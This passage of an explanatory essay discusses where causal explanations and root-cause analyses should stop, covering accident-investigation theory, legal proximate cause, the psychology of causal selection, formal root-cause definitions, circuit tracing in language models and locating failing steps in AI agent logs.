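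Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that a careless act wrongs anyone it injures, so he needed some other limit on liability. Lawyers call a cause within that limit a proximate cause. Andrews argued that the law stops following a series of events at some point because of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, and he called this "practical politics" rather than logic.

Andrews illustrated this with New York's rule on fires. If sparks from a careless railroad set fire to a haystack, and the burning haystack sets fire to its owner's house and a neighbour's, the owner can recover damages but the neighbour can't. The railroad caused the neighbour's loss as directly as the owner's. Other states drew the line elsewhere. Andrews regretted where New York had drawn it but insisted that it had to be drawn somewhere.

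Even so, Andrews didn't think a judge could stop wherever they liked. The dissent lists considerations such as whether one event led to the next without a break, how many other causes intervened, how foreseeable the harm was, and how far away it was in time and space. On these grounds, Andrews would have let Palsgraf keep the damages the jury had awarded. Law also has a reason for fixed cut-offs that most other investigations lack. People need to know in advance what they are liable for, and courts should treat similar cases alike, so even a crude line can be better than a fresh decision each time.

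### Rasmussen's stop-rules

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, applied this kind of analysis to accident investigation. His 1990 paper *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* starts with the statement that a short circuit caused a house fire. In a region of wooden houses with exposed wiring, people will accept this explanation at once. Where most houses are brick, they will want to know why the short circuit didn't blow a fuse, as it normally would, how the fire spread from the wire to the house, whether something unusually flammable was nearby, and what caused the short circuit.

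Someone who doubts that a short circuit caused a fire can point to another short circuit that started none. An investigator answers by dividing the story into smaller steps and looking for what was unusual at each, until the audience recognises every kind of step. Logic alone can't show that the account is then complete, because the doubter can always repeat the objection. How much detail is enough therefore depends on the audience's experience.

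Rasmussen concluded that an investigator usually accepts an event as the cause, and stops looking, in one of three situations:

- The information runs out, so the investigator can't follow the trail any further.
- The investigator finds a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation.
- The investigator finds something for which a cure is available.

The last two reasons for stopping depend on who is investigating. A maintenance engineer and a judge are familiar with different things and can apply different cures, so they may stop at different points on the same chain. Only the first reason, running out of information, seems independent of the investigator, and even that can depend on effort, since someone with more time or legal powers might find more.

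Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that investigators may stop at a cause because it is politically acceptable. An organisation may prefer not to look at events that would embarrass it or its contractors. Leveson also reports Rasmussen's explanation that investigators often blame operators because it is hard to continue a trace "through" a person. An engineer can examine a broken valve to see why it failed, but it is much harder to find out why someone turned the wrong handle. "Human error" is also a familiar explanation, so it meets two of the three conditions for stopping.

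*Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991) notes that relying on a pragmatic stop-rule has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones. If an investigation stops at an operator because earlier causes are hard to trace, readers can easily take it as a finding that the operator was to blame.

### Three aims, three stopping points

Rasmussen's 1990 paper distinguishes three aims of tracing causes, one of which is to explain what happened. An investigator with that aim stops at a familiar cause. A failed component is enough if components of that type sometimes fail. If the failure is surprising, or if a reasonable operator could have prevented the damage, the investigator will continue to a fault in design, manufacture or training.

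To allocate responsibility, an investigator looks for a person who made an error and was in control of their own actions. Rasmussen thought this rule tends to pick out the wrong people, because attention falls on those closest to the accident, who may have had little control over what they did. The law traditionally excuses people who were physically forced to act by someone else or had an epileptic fit, but Rasmussen asked whether it should also take more account of psychological limits.

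If the aim is to improve the system, the investigator looks for a point where an effective change is possible. Any change that breaks the chain will do, even if it is far from the start or alters something that worked as usual.

*Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (Leplat and Rasmussen, 1984) describes how far back to trace causes as "a matter of practical judgement" that depends on the purpose. In one example, a driver takes an unfamiliar lorry because his usual one has broken down. The replacement has faulty brakes and is then overloaded. Roadworks close the usual route, and the detour includes an unexpected steep slope. The driver loses control on a bend and hits a wall. Investigators with different purposes would stop tracing the causes of this accident at different points.

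| Aim | Rule for stopping | Possible ending in the lorry accident |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the event | A familiar, unusual event | The brakes were faulty and the road was steep |
| Allocate responsibility | A person who erred and was in control | Whoever released the lorry without checking its brakes |
| Improve the system | A point where a change would help | A warning about the slope on the detour |

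The warning would help even though the slope is a permanent feature of the road and nobody did anything wrong by leaving it there. But investigators can easily think of many changes that would have prevented a single accident. Leplat and Rasmussen therefore suggest drawing similar diagrams for many accidents, laying them over one another and choosing changes that would have interrupted several of the causal chains. This requires tracing every accident back to the same stage, so an organisation has good reason to agree on a stop-rule in advance.

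Investigators also pursue these aims today, sometimes for the same accident. Ladkin (2012) points out in *Root Cause Analysis* that civil aviation investigators look for factors that could lead to further accidents, while other investigations are mainly meant to divide responsibility among manufacturers, operators and individuals. Ladkin objects to definitions that treat prevention as the only aim.

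### How investigators stop in practice

Interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden support Rasmussen's third ending. *What you find is not always what you fix*, which presents the interviews, found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was already available. Investigators are supposed to find the causes first and then look for remedies, but here the available remedies helped determine which causes they found.

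This is sensible if the aim is to make one workplace safer by next month. But the interview study warns that it can hide the broader picture. If nobody records a cause because it has no cheap remedy, nobody will notice that it lay behind 20 accidents and would justify an expensive remedy. The study interviewed only 22 people, so it doesn't establish how common this habit is across the profession.

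Resources and beliefs may also affect where investigators stop. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators, who considered their staffing rather scarce and differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Cedergren and Petersen (2011) argue in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* that because the choice of stop-rule is arbitrary, investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen strongly influence the causes they emphasise. Safety researchers sum this up as "what you look for is what you find". These assumptions come from both the investigator and the method.

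Investigators often look for causes close to the event. *Learning from accident investigations* compared reports from three countries and found that, in each country, most of the causes reported were at the micro level, the one closest to the accident, rather than in relations between organisations or in regulation. About half of the recommendations concerned human factors.

A hospital death in Sweden provides an unusual test of whether different purposes lead to different stopping points. In October 2010, doctors moved a heart patient out of an intensive care unit a night early because the unit was running short of beds. A nurse in the new department later found the patient lifeless. Three organizations investigated the death, and *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares their reports.

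| Investigator | Main question | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own organisation | What happened, why, and how to avoid a repeat | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health regulator | Whether the hospital had met its legal duties | 24 months | 18 pages |
| The national accident authority | What happened, why, and how to avoid a repeat | 33 months | 81 pages |

All three explained the death by departures from normal practice that were close to the patient in time and place, although Wrigstad and colleagues had expected that they might reach different conclusions. Asking why there were too few beds would soon have led further from the patient.

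This is only weak evidence against the idea that purpose determines the stopping point, because two of the three bodies were asking exactly the same questions, and the third was judging the hospital's conduct, which also directs attention to the hospital. The case does show that a much longer investigation won't necessarily go further back. Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the similarity to a way of thinking common among people who analyse such events. Investigators can therefore follow a stop-rule out of habit, without asking whether it suits their purpose.

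### Which link people choose

Psychologists have tested which causes people pick when they can see the whole chain. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments with chains that ended badly, for example in a forest fire. *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) later found that people tended to choose the more recent cause if the whole chain was physical, but the earlier cause if it was a human action. On this pattern, when sunlight through broken glass starts a fire, people will tend to name the sunlight if hail broke the glass, but the vandal if someone smashed it on purpose. Hart and Honoré had described much the same pattern.

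In their second experiment, Hilton and colleagues asked what might explain these preferences. People's choices were more closely related to whether they thought a cause was enough to produce the outcome than to whether the two tended to occur together. This accounted for only part of the preference for human actions.

An earlier experiment by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife dying. He had been delayed by his decision to stop at a bar and by three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. Asked to change one event so that the story ended differently, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. An investigator who asks "what if?" at each step may well be open to the same bias, although choosing which event to undo is not quite the same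 as naming a cause.

Where a trace stops also depends on the reader's point of view. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. All participants had the same facts, but those who imagined being in Mr Jones's family tended to mentally undo something he had done, particularly if it was unusual, such as taking a scenic route home. Those who imagined being in the teenager's family more often undid something the teenager had done.

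People see an action as more of a cause when it breaks a rule, much as they do when it is unusual. Woodward describes an experiment by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) in which a secretary can't take down an important message because all the pens are gone. An administrative employee and a professor have each taken one, but only the employee had permission. People agree more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the employee did, although the pens ran out only because both took one.

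Icard and colleagues offer a formula that predicts many of these judgments:

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The necessity of a cause C is the probability that removing C would have prevented the effect, and its sufficiency is the probability that introducing C would produce the effect. Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, and dry leaves are present 90% of the time and lit matches 10% of the time.

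- Match: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Leaves: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The leaves were as necessary for the fire as the match, but the rarer condition gets a far higher rating. If either condition alone could start the fire, and both were present, necessity would be zero and each condition's rating would equal its frequency, so the more common one would be rated higher. Experiments also confirm this reversal.

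The formula doesn't always work. In another experiment, two balls had to get past barriers to knock a third ball through a gate, and neither got past. The formula implies that participants should blame the ball that the barrier usually stopped, but they were evenly divided. The formula also compares independent conditions that occur side by side, so it doesn't show how many steps back to trace.

Mill's word "capricious" is therefore too harsh, since people choose in fairly regular ways. Woodward suggests that these regularities may be useful because they often direct attention to the cause it would make most sense to change. For example, someone who wants to start a fire in dry woodland needs a match, not more leaves. Shared habits also help explain why people so often agree on a stopping point without discussing it. But a habit that works in everyday life can fail in an investigation, for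 instance if investigators stop at a careless worker when the machine needs changing.

### When a stopping point is a mistake

Leveson calls the choice of the first event in an accident chain arbitrary because one can always add earlier events. This is right in the sense that the causal facts alone don't determine where to stop. But many of Leveson's own examples are of investigators and companies that stopped in the wrong place, and no place could be wrong if the choice were arbitrary in every way.

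In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, and the pilot could land only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers forcing it shut. US government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changing the aircraft's design instead. The door could look closed from outside when it wasn't, and the warning system in the cockpit could fail. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard from every DC-10 only after this second accident.

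The baggage handler's action was a real cause of the first accident. Stopping there was a mistake because the purpose was to prevent another accident, and a remedy aimed at handlers left the door and the floor as dangerous as before. Engineers had said so at the time. If a company's purpose were to protect its reputation, the same stopping point might have seemed good, so it matters whose purpose an investigation serves.

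Whether something is labeled a "cause" can also have fatal effects. Before a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, other aircraft of the same type had had incidents involving their flight control computers. Nobody had officially called the computers a cause of those incidents, so the manufacturer's modification was recommended but not mandatory. The airline decided to wait until the computers next needed repair, and the aircraft that crashed had not been modified.

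Someone can also stop a trace in the wrong place when allocating responsibility. In 1994, US forces shot down a US Army helicopter over northern Iraq. The official report stated that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency, which made them seem partly at fault. According to an independent account that Leveson cites, the operation's US commander had made an exception for helicopters, so the pilots were following orders. By Rasmussen's rule for responsibility, the trace should have gone at least one step further back.

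But going further back isn't always enough. After the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people, the plant's owner, Union Carbide, and the Indian government both blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes. Nobody had inserted a safety disk to keep water out of a tank of toxic methyl isocyanate. A longer trace would lead from the worker to the supervisor who should have been there, and then to the cost-cutting that had abolished the post.

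But the worker's branch is only one of many. The chemical should have been no warmer than 5°C, but managers had turned off the refrigeration to save money, and it was usually nearly 20°C. They had also raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C. The equipment meant to neutralise or burn off escaping gas couldn't have coped with the amount released. For preventing another disaster, Leveson thinks where the trace stops matters less than the error of following a single chain. A stop-rule for prevention has to specify how many branches to follow as well as how far.

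A causal trace can also go too far. Leveson mentions the agricultural policies that led to the production of such a dangerous chemical in India. Those policies belong in a history of the disaster and might matter to a government, but a manager with a week to make a similar plant safer would do better to check the refrigeration.

### Could an objective criterion replace judgment?

Some philosophers think that a good criterion could settle the matter without reference to anyone's purposes. They have proposed at least three.

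Under the rule of **proportionality**, a cause should contain as much detail as the effect depends on, and no more. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The cause is that the triangle was red, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. The cause of the applicant's score is likewise the clean record, not the exact dates of the payments. This is a good rule for how precisely to describe a cause, but often not for how far back to trace. If having a job always led to a clean record and not having a job never did, the job and the record would be equally proportional to the score.

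A good cause is **stable**, meaning that it produces its effect under a wide range of conditions. The lender's simplified formula is 20 + 60B. Among the 100 past applicants, 80% of those with jobs had clean records, compared with 20% of those without jobs. We assume that having a job causes this difference, and that a good economy affects the chance of having a job to the same extent.

| Change | Average effect on the score |
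|---|---|
| From missed payments to a clean record | 60 points |
| From no job to a steady job | 36 points |
| From a bad economy to a good one | About 22 points |

In a single chain like this, a cause has less influence the further it is from the outcome, because every link can fail. A rule that selects the most stable cause would therefore select the nearest one, and the trace would stop almost immediately. That would be a poor rule for a government that wants to know why scores in a region have fallen.

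Stability can also favour an earlier cause if that cause can produce the effect by several routes. Woodward gives the example of a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Without this infection, the malnutrition would probably have led to death by another one, whereas the infection might have been harmless to a well-fed person. Woodward expects a doctor completing a death certificate to name the infection, and a public health researcher to name the malnutrition. The formula that predicts people's judgments favours the infection because it is rarer. Woodward thinks there is a strong case for naming the malnutrition, because strengthening the patient's immune system would protect against all the infections. Rarity and stability are both reasonable criteria, but they give different answers here, and Woodward's preference for the malnutrition depends on the aim of preventing deaths.

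Franklin-Hall combines stability with brevity. The best explanation rules out as few possibilities as it can while making the event as secure as it can, so an extra detail belongs only if it adds enough security to justify including it. This explains, without appealing to what listeners know, why we leave out the oxygen and the exact position of every molecule. But Franklin-Hall accepts that several explanations of one event can be equally economical, since a more detailed one may also make the event more secure. The criterion then doesn't settle which is best, and the context determines which one people give.

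*Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept* (Ross, 2018) argues that scientists select causes by how well they control the outcome. Scientists first decide exactly what they want to explain, then keep the factors that have some control over it, and finally select those with the particular kind of control they need. The paper's main example is the ten-step process by which cells break down glucose for energy. Biologists usually cite the whole sequence rather than a single root cause, so a trace needn't end in one event.

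Ross accepts that this kind of selection is pragmatic, because it depends on the goal of control. But given that goal, whether a factor provides control is a matter of fact, not preference. Ross's proposal is the most convincing of the three, and it fits the accident cases well. For example, McDonnell Douglas was wrong on an engineering question when it expected a remedy aimed at baggage handlers to keep cargo doors shut.

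However, someone has to choose the goal and the person who will do the controlling. The loan applicant can influence their payment record and perhaps their job, the lender can change the formula, and a central bank can change interest rates. Even if all three used the same causal graph and applied Ross's criterion correctly, each would end the trace in a different place.

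## Can an algorithm decide where to stop?

An algorithm can only partly decide where to stop. It can search a causal graph much faster than a person and apply a stopping rule the same way every time. But someone has to write that rule and decide which variables to include, what counts as normal and how complete the explanation must be. Changing one of these settings can change which root cause the algorithm identifies, even when the facts stay the same.

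### Explanations for a particular listener

If someone already knows that the loan applicant has a steady job, mentioning the job explains nothing to them. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, turn this idea into a definition. They start with a causal graph, an equation for each variable in it, and the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact then explains an outcome to that listener if it meets four conditions:

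1. The outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible, so the listener has no doubt that it happened.
2. In each of those situations where the fact is true, it causes the outcome.
3. The fact contains nothing superfluous.
4. The listener thinks the fact may be true but doesn't yet know that it is.

The fourth condition makes the stopping point depend on what the listener already knows. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A listener who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while one who already knows the danger of asbestos needs to hear about his job.

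The definition can still allow several explanations. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. A listener who knows only that at least one of them dropped a match can accept either arsonist's match as an explanation. If the first arsonist drops a match if and only if someone pays him, the payment also meets all four conditions, so the definition doesn't settle whether to stop at the match or go back to the payment.

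Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. In one example, Victoria has a tan, which she may have got on holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday alone isn't a full explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 90%, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. Adding "and it was sunny" raises the goodness to 1 but makes the explanation less likely to be true. If there is a 50% chance that she went, there is a 45% chance that she went and it was sunny. Someone has to decide how to weigh goodness against probability.

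The choice of variables also matters, because an explanation can mention only variables named in the model. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows of one possible cause, a faulty picture tube, but also knows that the picture sometimes disappears when the tube is fine. In this model, the blank screen has no full explanation. Adding a variable for the unknown other cause would provide one, even though nobody would have learned anything new about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare this to naming a god to explain a strange event, or giving a cluster of symptoms a medical name.

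Software often has no information about what its users know, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed rule. The paper explains the actions of a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II through the causal chain from each action to the reward it serves. The rule keeps only the first and last links of that chain. It requires a causal graph, which the researchers supplied.

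In an experiment with 120 people, these causal explanations helped participants predict the program's actions better than two alternatives did, and participants found them more satisfying. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. These results are evidence for the method as a whole, but not for its stop-rule, because the experiment didn't compare different places to cut the chain. In the main worked example, the chain is too short for the rule to omit anything.

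### The root cause in one person's case

Backward tracing needs a formal definition. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a cause, then the cause of that cause, and so on, can end at something that didn't cause the outcome. The paper's example is a pair of equations, but a power cut has the same structure. When the mains supply fails, a hospital's backup generator starts and keeps the lights on. The power cut caused the generator to run, and the generator caused the lights to be on. But the power cut didn't cause the lights to be on, because they would have been on without it.

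Lu and colleagues therefore check each candidate directly against the final outcome. A variable is a root cause for a particular individual if it meets two conditions:

- **Cause:** changing the variable would change the outcome for that individual.
- **Root:** no other variable in the model affects the outcome through this one.

In the hospital, the mains supply does not meet the first condition, and the generator does not meet the second because the mains supply acts through the generator, so only the two together count as the root cause.

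The same causal graph can give different root causes for different people. Suppose that an unhealthy diet can lead to heart disease, which can lead to high blood pressure, and that a patient has all three. If the diet led to the heart disease and the heart disease raised the blood pressure, the diet is the root cause. If the heart disease raised the blood pressure but would have developed on any diet, the heart disease is the root cause. If neither affected the blood pressure, the root cause is outside the graph.

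Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on a different diet. Lu and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a variable meets both conditions, given what is known about the patient. One of their examples is a patient with high blood pressure and heart disease who doesn't exercise and eats badly.

| Candidate | Probability that it is a cause | Probability that it is the root cause |
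|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 34% | 34% |
| Unhealthy diet | 19% | 19% |
| Heart disease | 72% | 24% |
| None of the listed variables | – | 22% |

Heart disease is the most likely cause but not the most likely root cause. In this model, it is a third as common among people with good habits as among people with this patient's habits, so its probability falls from 72% as a cause to 24% as a root cause.

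The result also depends on how the analyst groups the candidates. If a doctor knows only that a patient has high blood pressure, the probability of being the root cause is 30% for heart disease, 18% for diet and 14% for lack of exercise. But if the doctor treats diet and exercise as one candidate, its probability is 32%, higher than that of heart disease. The probability that none of the listed variables is the root cause is higher still, at 37%.

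That last figure is a useful warning that a model may be missing something, but it can't show what. Adding an earlier cause to the model, such as low income, can move the root further back, as with the causal attributions for the loan applicant.

The method needs data on how often the variables occur in combination and an order in which no variable causes an earlier one, but not a full causal graph. However, the formula for estimating the probability relies on assumptions that Lu and colleagues describe as strong and generally untestable. One is that causes promote their effects and never prevent them. The power cut example violates this assumption, because a working mains supply keeps the generator off. The definition gives the right answer in that case if we already know the mechanism, but we can't rely on the formula to recover it from data.

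### Surprising events in a chain

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, look for the points in a chain where something unusual happened. Their pathway explanation score measures how likely the whole chain becomes once its root causes have occurred:

score = 1 − log P(all events in the pathway, given that we make the root causes happen) / log P(outcome)

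The probabilities describe normal conditions. A score of 1 means everything else was bound to follow from the root causes. The score can be negative if the story is less likely than the outcome it is supposed to explain.

Their main example is an abstract chain of four events. For a concrete version, suppose a pipe bursts, the basement floods, the pump that should remove the water fails, and the building loses power. Each event after the first can happen only if the one before it has.

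| Event | Probability, given the event before it |
|---|---|
| The pipe bursts | 1 in 1,000 |
| The basement floods | Certain |
| The pump fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| The building loses power | 1 in 100 |

The probability of the power loss is therefore 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. If the root causes are the burst pipe and the pump failure, the remaining events have a probability of 1 in 100, or 10⁻². The score is the exponents' ratio subtracted from 1, which is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

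| Root causes | Score |
|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 0.375 |
| Burst pipe and pump failure | 0.75 |
| Burst pipe, pump failure and the power loss itself | 1 |

The flood adds nothing because it was certain once the pipe had burst. The pump failure counts as a root cause even though it comes late in the chain, so this method doesn't simply go back as far as it can.

For a fixed set of events, each root cause adds a fixed amount to the score, so an algorithm can find the best set of any size by repeatedly adding the event that raises the score most. But it can't determine how many root causes to include. In this example, a required score of 0.7 gives two root causes and 0.9 gives three. Haghighat and Janzing prefer fewer root causes and a score "reasonably close to 1", which leaves the exact threshold to the user. A perfect score here also requires listing the power loss as one of its own root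 causes, which means that part of it remains unexplained.

The score also depends on what is normal. If pumps of this kind fail one time in ten, the pump failure adds only 0.17 to the score instead of 0.375, because the same failure is being compared with a different norm. Similarly, in Rasmussen's example of a house fire, a short circuit was a sufficient explanation in only one of the two regions.

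A low score can show that a story is missing a causal link. Haghighat and Janzing asked a large language model for a realistic account of how someone became homeless. In the model's story, a man developed schizophrenia, lost three jobs, was evicted, had no family to turn to and ended up living on the streets. They then asked the same model how likely each step was, given the one before. The answers were 55%, 80%, 5% and 20%, and the overall score was only 0.29. The 5% was for the step from eviction to having no family to turn to, and an eviction doesn't explain why someone lacks family support. A sibling had cut contact with the man after an incident during his illness, so the story needed a causal link from the illness to the lack of support.

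This check found a real gap, but the same language model produced both the story and the probabilities. Haghighat and Janzing warn that even a high score wouldn't prove the causal graph is right.

### Tracing inside a neural network

SHAP and LIME go directly from a model's output to its inputs. An attribution graph shows the steps in between. It traces the output, such as the next word a language model predicts, back through the model's internal components to the words of the prompt. Each arrow in the graph has a number for how much one component contributed to another. Researchers call the part of the network that matters for a particular behaviour a circuit, and finding it circuit tracing.

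One well-studied circuit finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers have identified components that respond to Dallas, others that represent Texas, and others that promote the answer "Austin". The model therefore seems to work out the state first and then its capital.

A full graph would be far too large to read, so researchers remove most of it. Suppose that five components contribute 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 points to an output of 100, and that the contributions simply add up. Three common types of cut-off would keep different numbers of them:

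- **A minimum attribution** of 12 points keeps three components.
- **A fidelity target** of 90% keeps four, because the first three account for only 85 points.
- **A component budget** of two keeps two.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back from the model's five highest-scoring candidates for the next word and keeps a neuron only if its attribution exceeds 0.5% of those candidates' combined score. It also groups neurons with similar roles and uses language models to describe each group, which people used to do by hand. For the Dallas circuit, these descriptions predicted what the groups respond to about as well as human descriptions did, and predicted the groups' effects on the output better. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it keeps the best-scoring of several attempts. A person still chooses the number of groups.

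Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, describe the search for a circuit as finding the smallest part of the graph that meets a fidelity target. They consider a circuit sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the full model's accuracy on the task, and they remove any component whose absence makes less difference than a set threshold. The researchers choose both numbers. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge a problem with checking the result, since researchers often test a circuit by switching off components, which is also how they found it.

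Someone first has to choose what counts as a component. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that there is no obvious best way to divide a neural network into parts, and that single neurons often don't correspond to one understandable computation. Their method instead splits the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, into pieces. It looks for a division in which each output needs as few pieces as possible and removing the others does little harm. This makes the choice of units less arbitrary, but researchers still chose to prefer few, simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues add that treating the pieces as the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that large networks have such mechanisms.

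### When the threshold changes the answer

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much a fidelity target can matter. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in two ways. One version had ordinary training, while the other, the robust version, was also trained on inputs slightly distorted to confuse it. Elimadi wanted to know which version had the simpler circuit for a task that both did almost perfectly. The task was to continue sentences such as "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the keys to", where the correct next word is "Anna".

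The full graph has 32,491 connections. Elimadi ranked them by attribution, kept the top ones, and gave the rest the values they would have had if the two names had been swapped. Fidelity is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that the kept connections restore. It is 0% when every connection has its swapped value and 100% when the model is intact.

| Fidelity target | Connections needed, ordinary version | Connections needed, robust version |
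|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary version has the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, and the two are tied at 80% and 85%. The robust version's circuit is a quarter the size of the ordinary version's at 90% and an eighth the size at 95%, where the ordinary version needs almost half of its connections. A researcher who used only one target could have concluded that the ordinary version is simpler, that the robust version is simpler, or that they are tied.

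The ties are only approximate because Elimadi tested a limited set of sizes. The advantage at high fidelity seems solid for this task, since it also appeared in every other robust version that passed the initial checks and in a pair of models trained on different text. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, and by that standard the ordinary version never wins. But 85% is also a threshold that a person chose. Averaging fidelity over all the sizes tested gives the opposite result, with 0.87 for the ordinary version and 0.60 for the robust one.

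### Finding the step where an AI agent went wrong

AI agents use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web and running code. Several agents often work together and instruct one another. When they fail, developers want to know which step to fix, but the log may contain hundreds of steps.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 logs of failed tasks in software repair, travel planning and other areas. People marked the root cause in each, following written rules:

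- The root cause is the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error, if the error was relevant to the failure and still uncorrected at the end.
- An error that an agent later repaired doesn't count.
- A step that only carries out, passes on or reveals an existing error doesn't count.
- If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another follows it, the root cause is the instruction. The second agent's step counts only if it introduces a new decisive error.

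In one log, an agent looking for accommodation recorded nightly prices as if they covered a two-night stay. A later step corrected the budget for food and activities but not the accommodation total. Under these rules, the root cause is step 73, where the agent first made this error.

Other researchers use different rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, a benchmark called TraceElephant marks the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. In the travel example, that point could come much later, at the last check that might have caught the mistake. Another benchmark separately marks the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of trouble. An algorithm that does well under one rule could therefore give wrong answers under another.

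Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods and their new one, RCTA, all using the same language model. RCTA first picks out suspicious steps, then compares them with earlier instructions to find where the error began. The table also shows how often two people marking the same log agreed.

| | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
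| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |
| Agreement between two people | 66.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% |

RCTA nearly doubled the best existing score for finding the exact step but missed it in three-quarters of the logs. Its score for finding the responsible agent is less impressive than it looks, because a method that always named the agent most often responsible in each type of task would score 40.3%. With other language models, RCTA found the exact step in 13.5% to 31.5% of a sample of 200 logs.

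The disagreements among human annotators are more informative about stop-rules. The 22 annotators were computer science students who had the same definition and the complete logs, yet in 38.1% of pairs they chose steps more than 20 apart. Some of this may be oversight rather than a difference in judgment, since the average log has 156 steps. But the rules also require someone to judge which error was "decisive". Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 logs they reviewed because of unresolved ambiguity or inadequate labels. The algorithms' scores therefore measure agreement with labels that people had already worked to make consistent.

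The human row suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task and not only in the software. It isn't a strict upper limit for the algorithms, because it covers only 310 pairs of annotations and compares people with each other instead of with the final labels.

The rules also limit the trace to steps recorded in the log. The accommodation agent may have misread the prices because a website displayed them badly, or because its language model had seen few similar examples in training. The method can't identify either as the root cause because neither is a recorded step. Like SHAP, it stops at a boundary someone chose before the analysis.

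### One applicant, three stopping points

The rules of Halpern and Pearl, Lu and colleagues, and Haghighat and Janzing can give different answers even with the same causal graph and the same probabilities. One example is the chain from the local economy to the job, the payment record and the score, with the simplified formula that gives 80 points for a clean record and 20 without one. Suppose the economy is good half the time, and everyone has a job when it is good and nobody does when it is bad. The lender's definition of a clean record is so strict that only one in 100 people with a job meets it, and nobody without a job does. The applicant scores 80.

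| Rule | Where the trace ends |
|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, for a listener who knows the graph and the score | Nothing is left to explain |
| Lu and colleagues | The good economy |
| Haghighat and Janzing, with one root cause | The clean record |

The listener can work out from the score that the record is clean, the applicant has a job and the economy is good, so no fact in the graph is new to them. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the economy is the root cause because the applicant would have scored 20 in a bad economy, and nothing in the graph affects the economy. Under Haghighat and Janzing's rule, the surprising event is the clean record, which has a pathway score of 0.87, compared with only 0.13 for the economy. Each answer is correct under its own rule, so someone still has to choose the rule.

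Additional software could make some of the remaining choices. A language model can suggest variables, as it did in the homelessness example, and a company could set a threshold by fitting it to its investigators' past decisions. But the software would be copying human judgments, and people who follow the same written rule often disagree. The company could instead choose the threshold that minimises the total harm from explanations that are too long or too short, but someone would first have to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is.

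Analysts can at least set the variables, the standard of normality and the threshold before they see the result, then repeat the search with other reasonable settings. If the root cause stays the same, the exact settings matter little. If it changes, just as the simpler model changed in Elimadi's experiment, they should report the settings with the answer.

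## Where should the explanation of a decision stop for each purpose?

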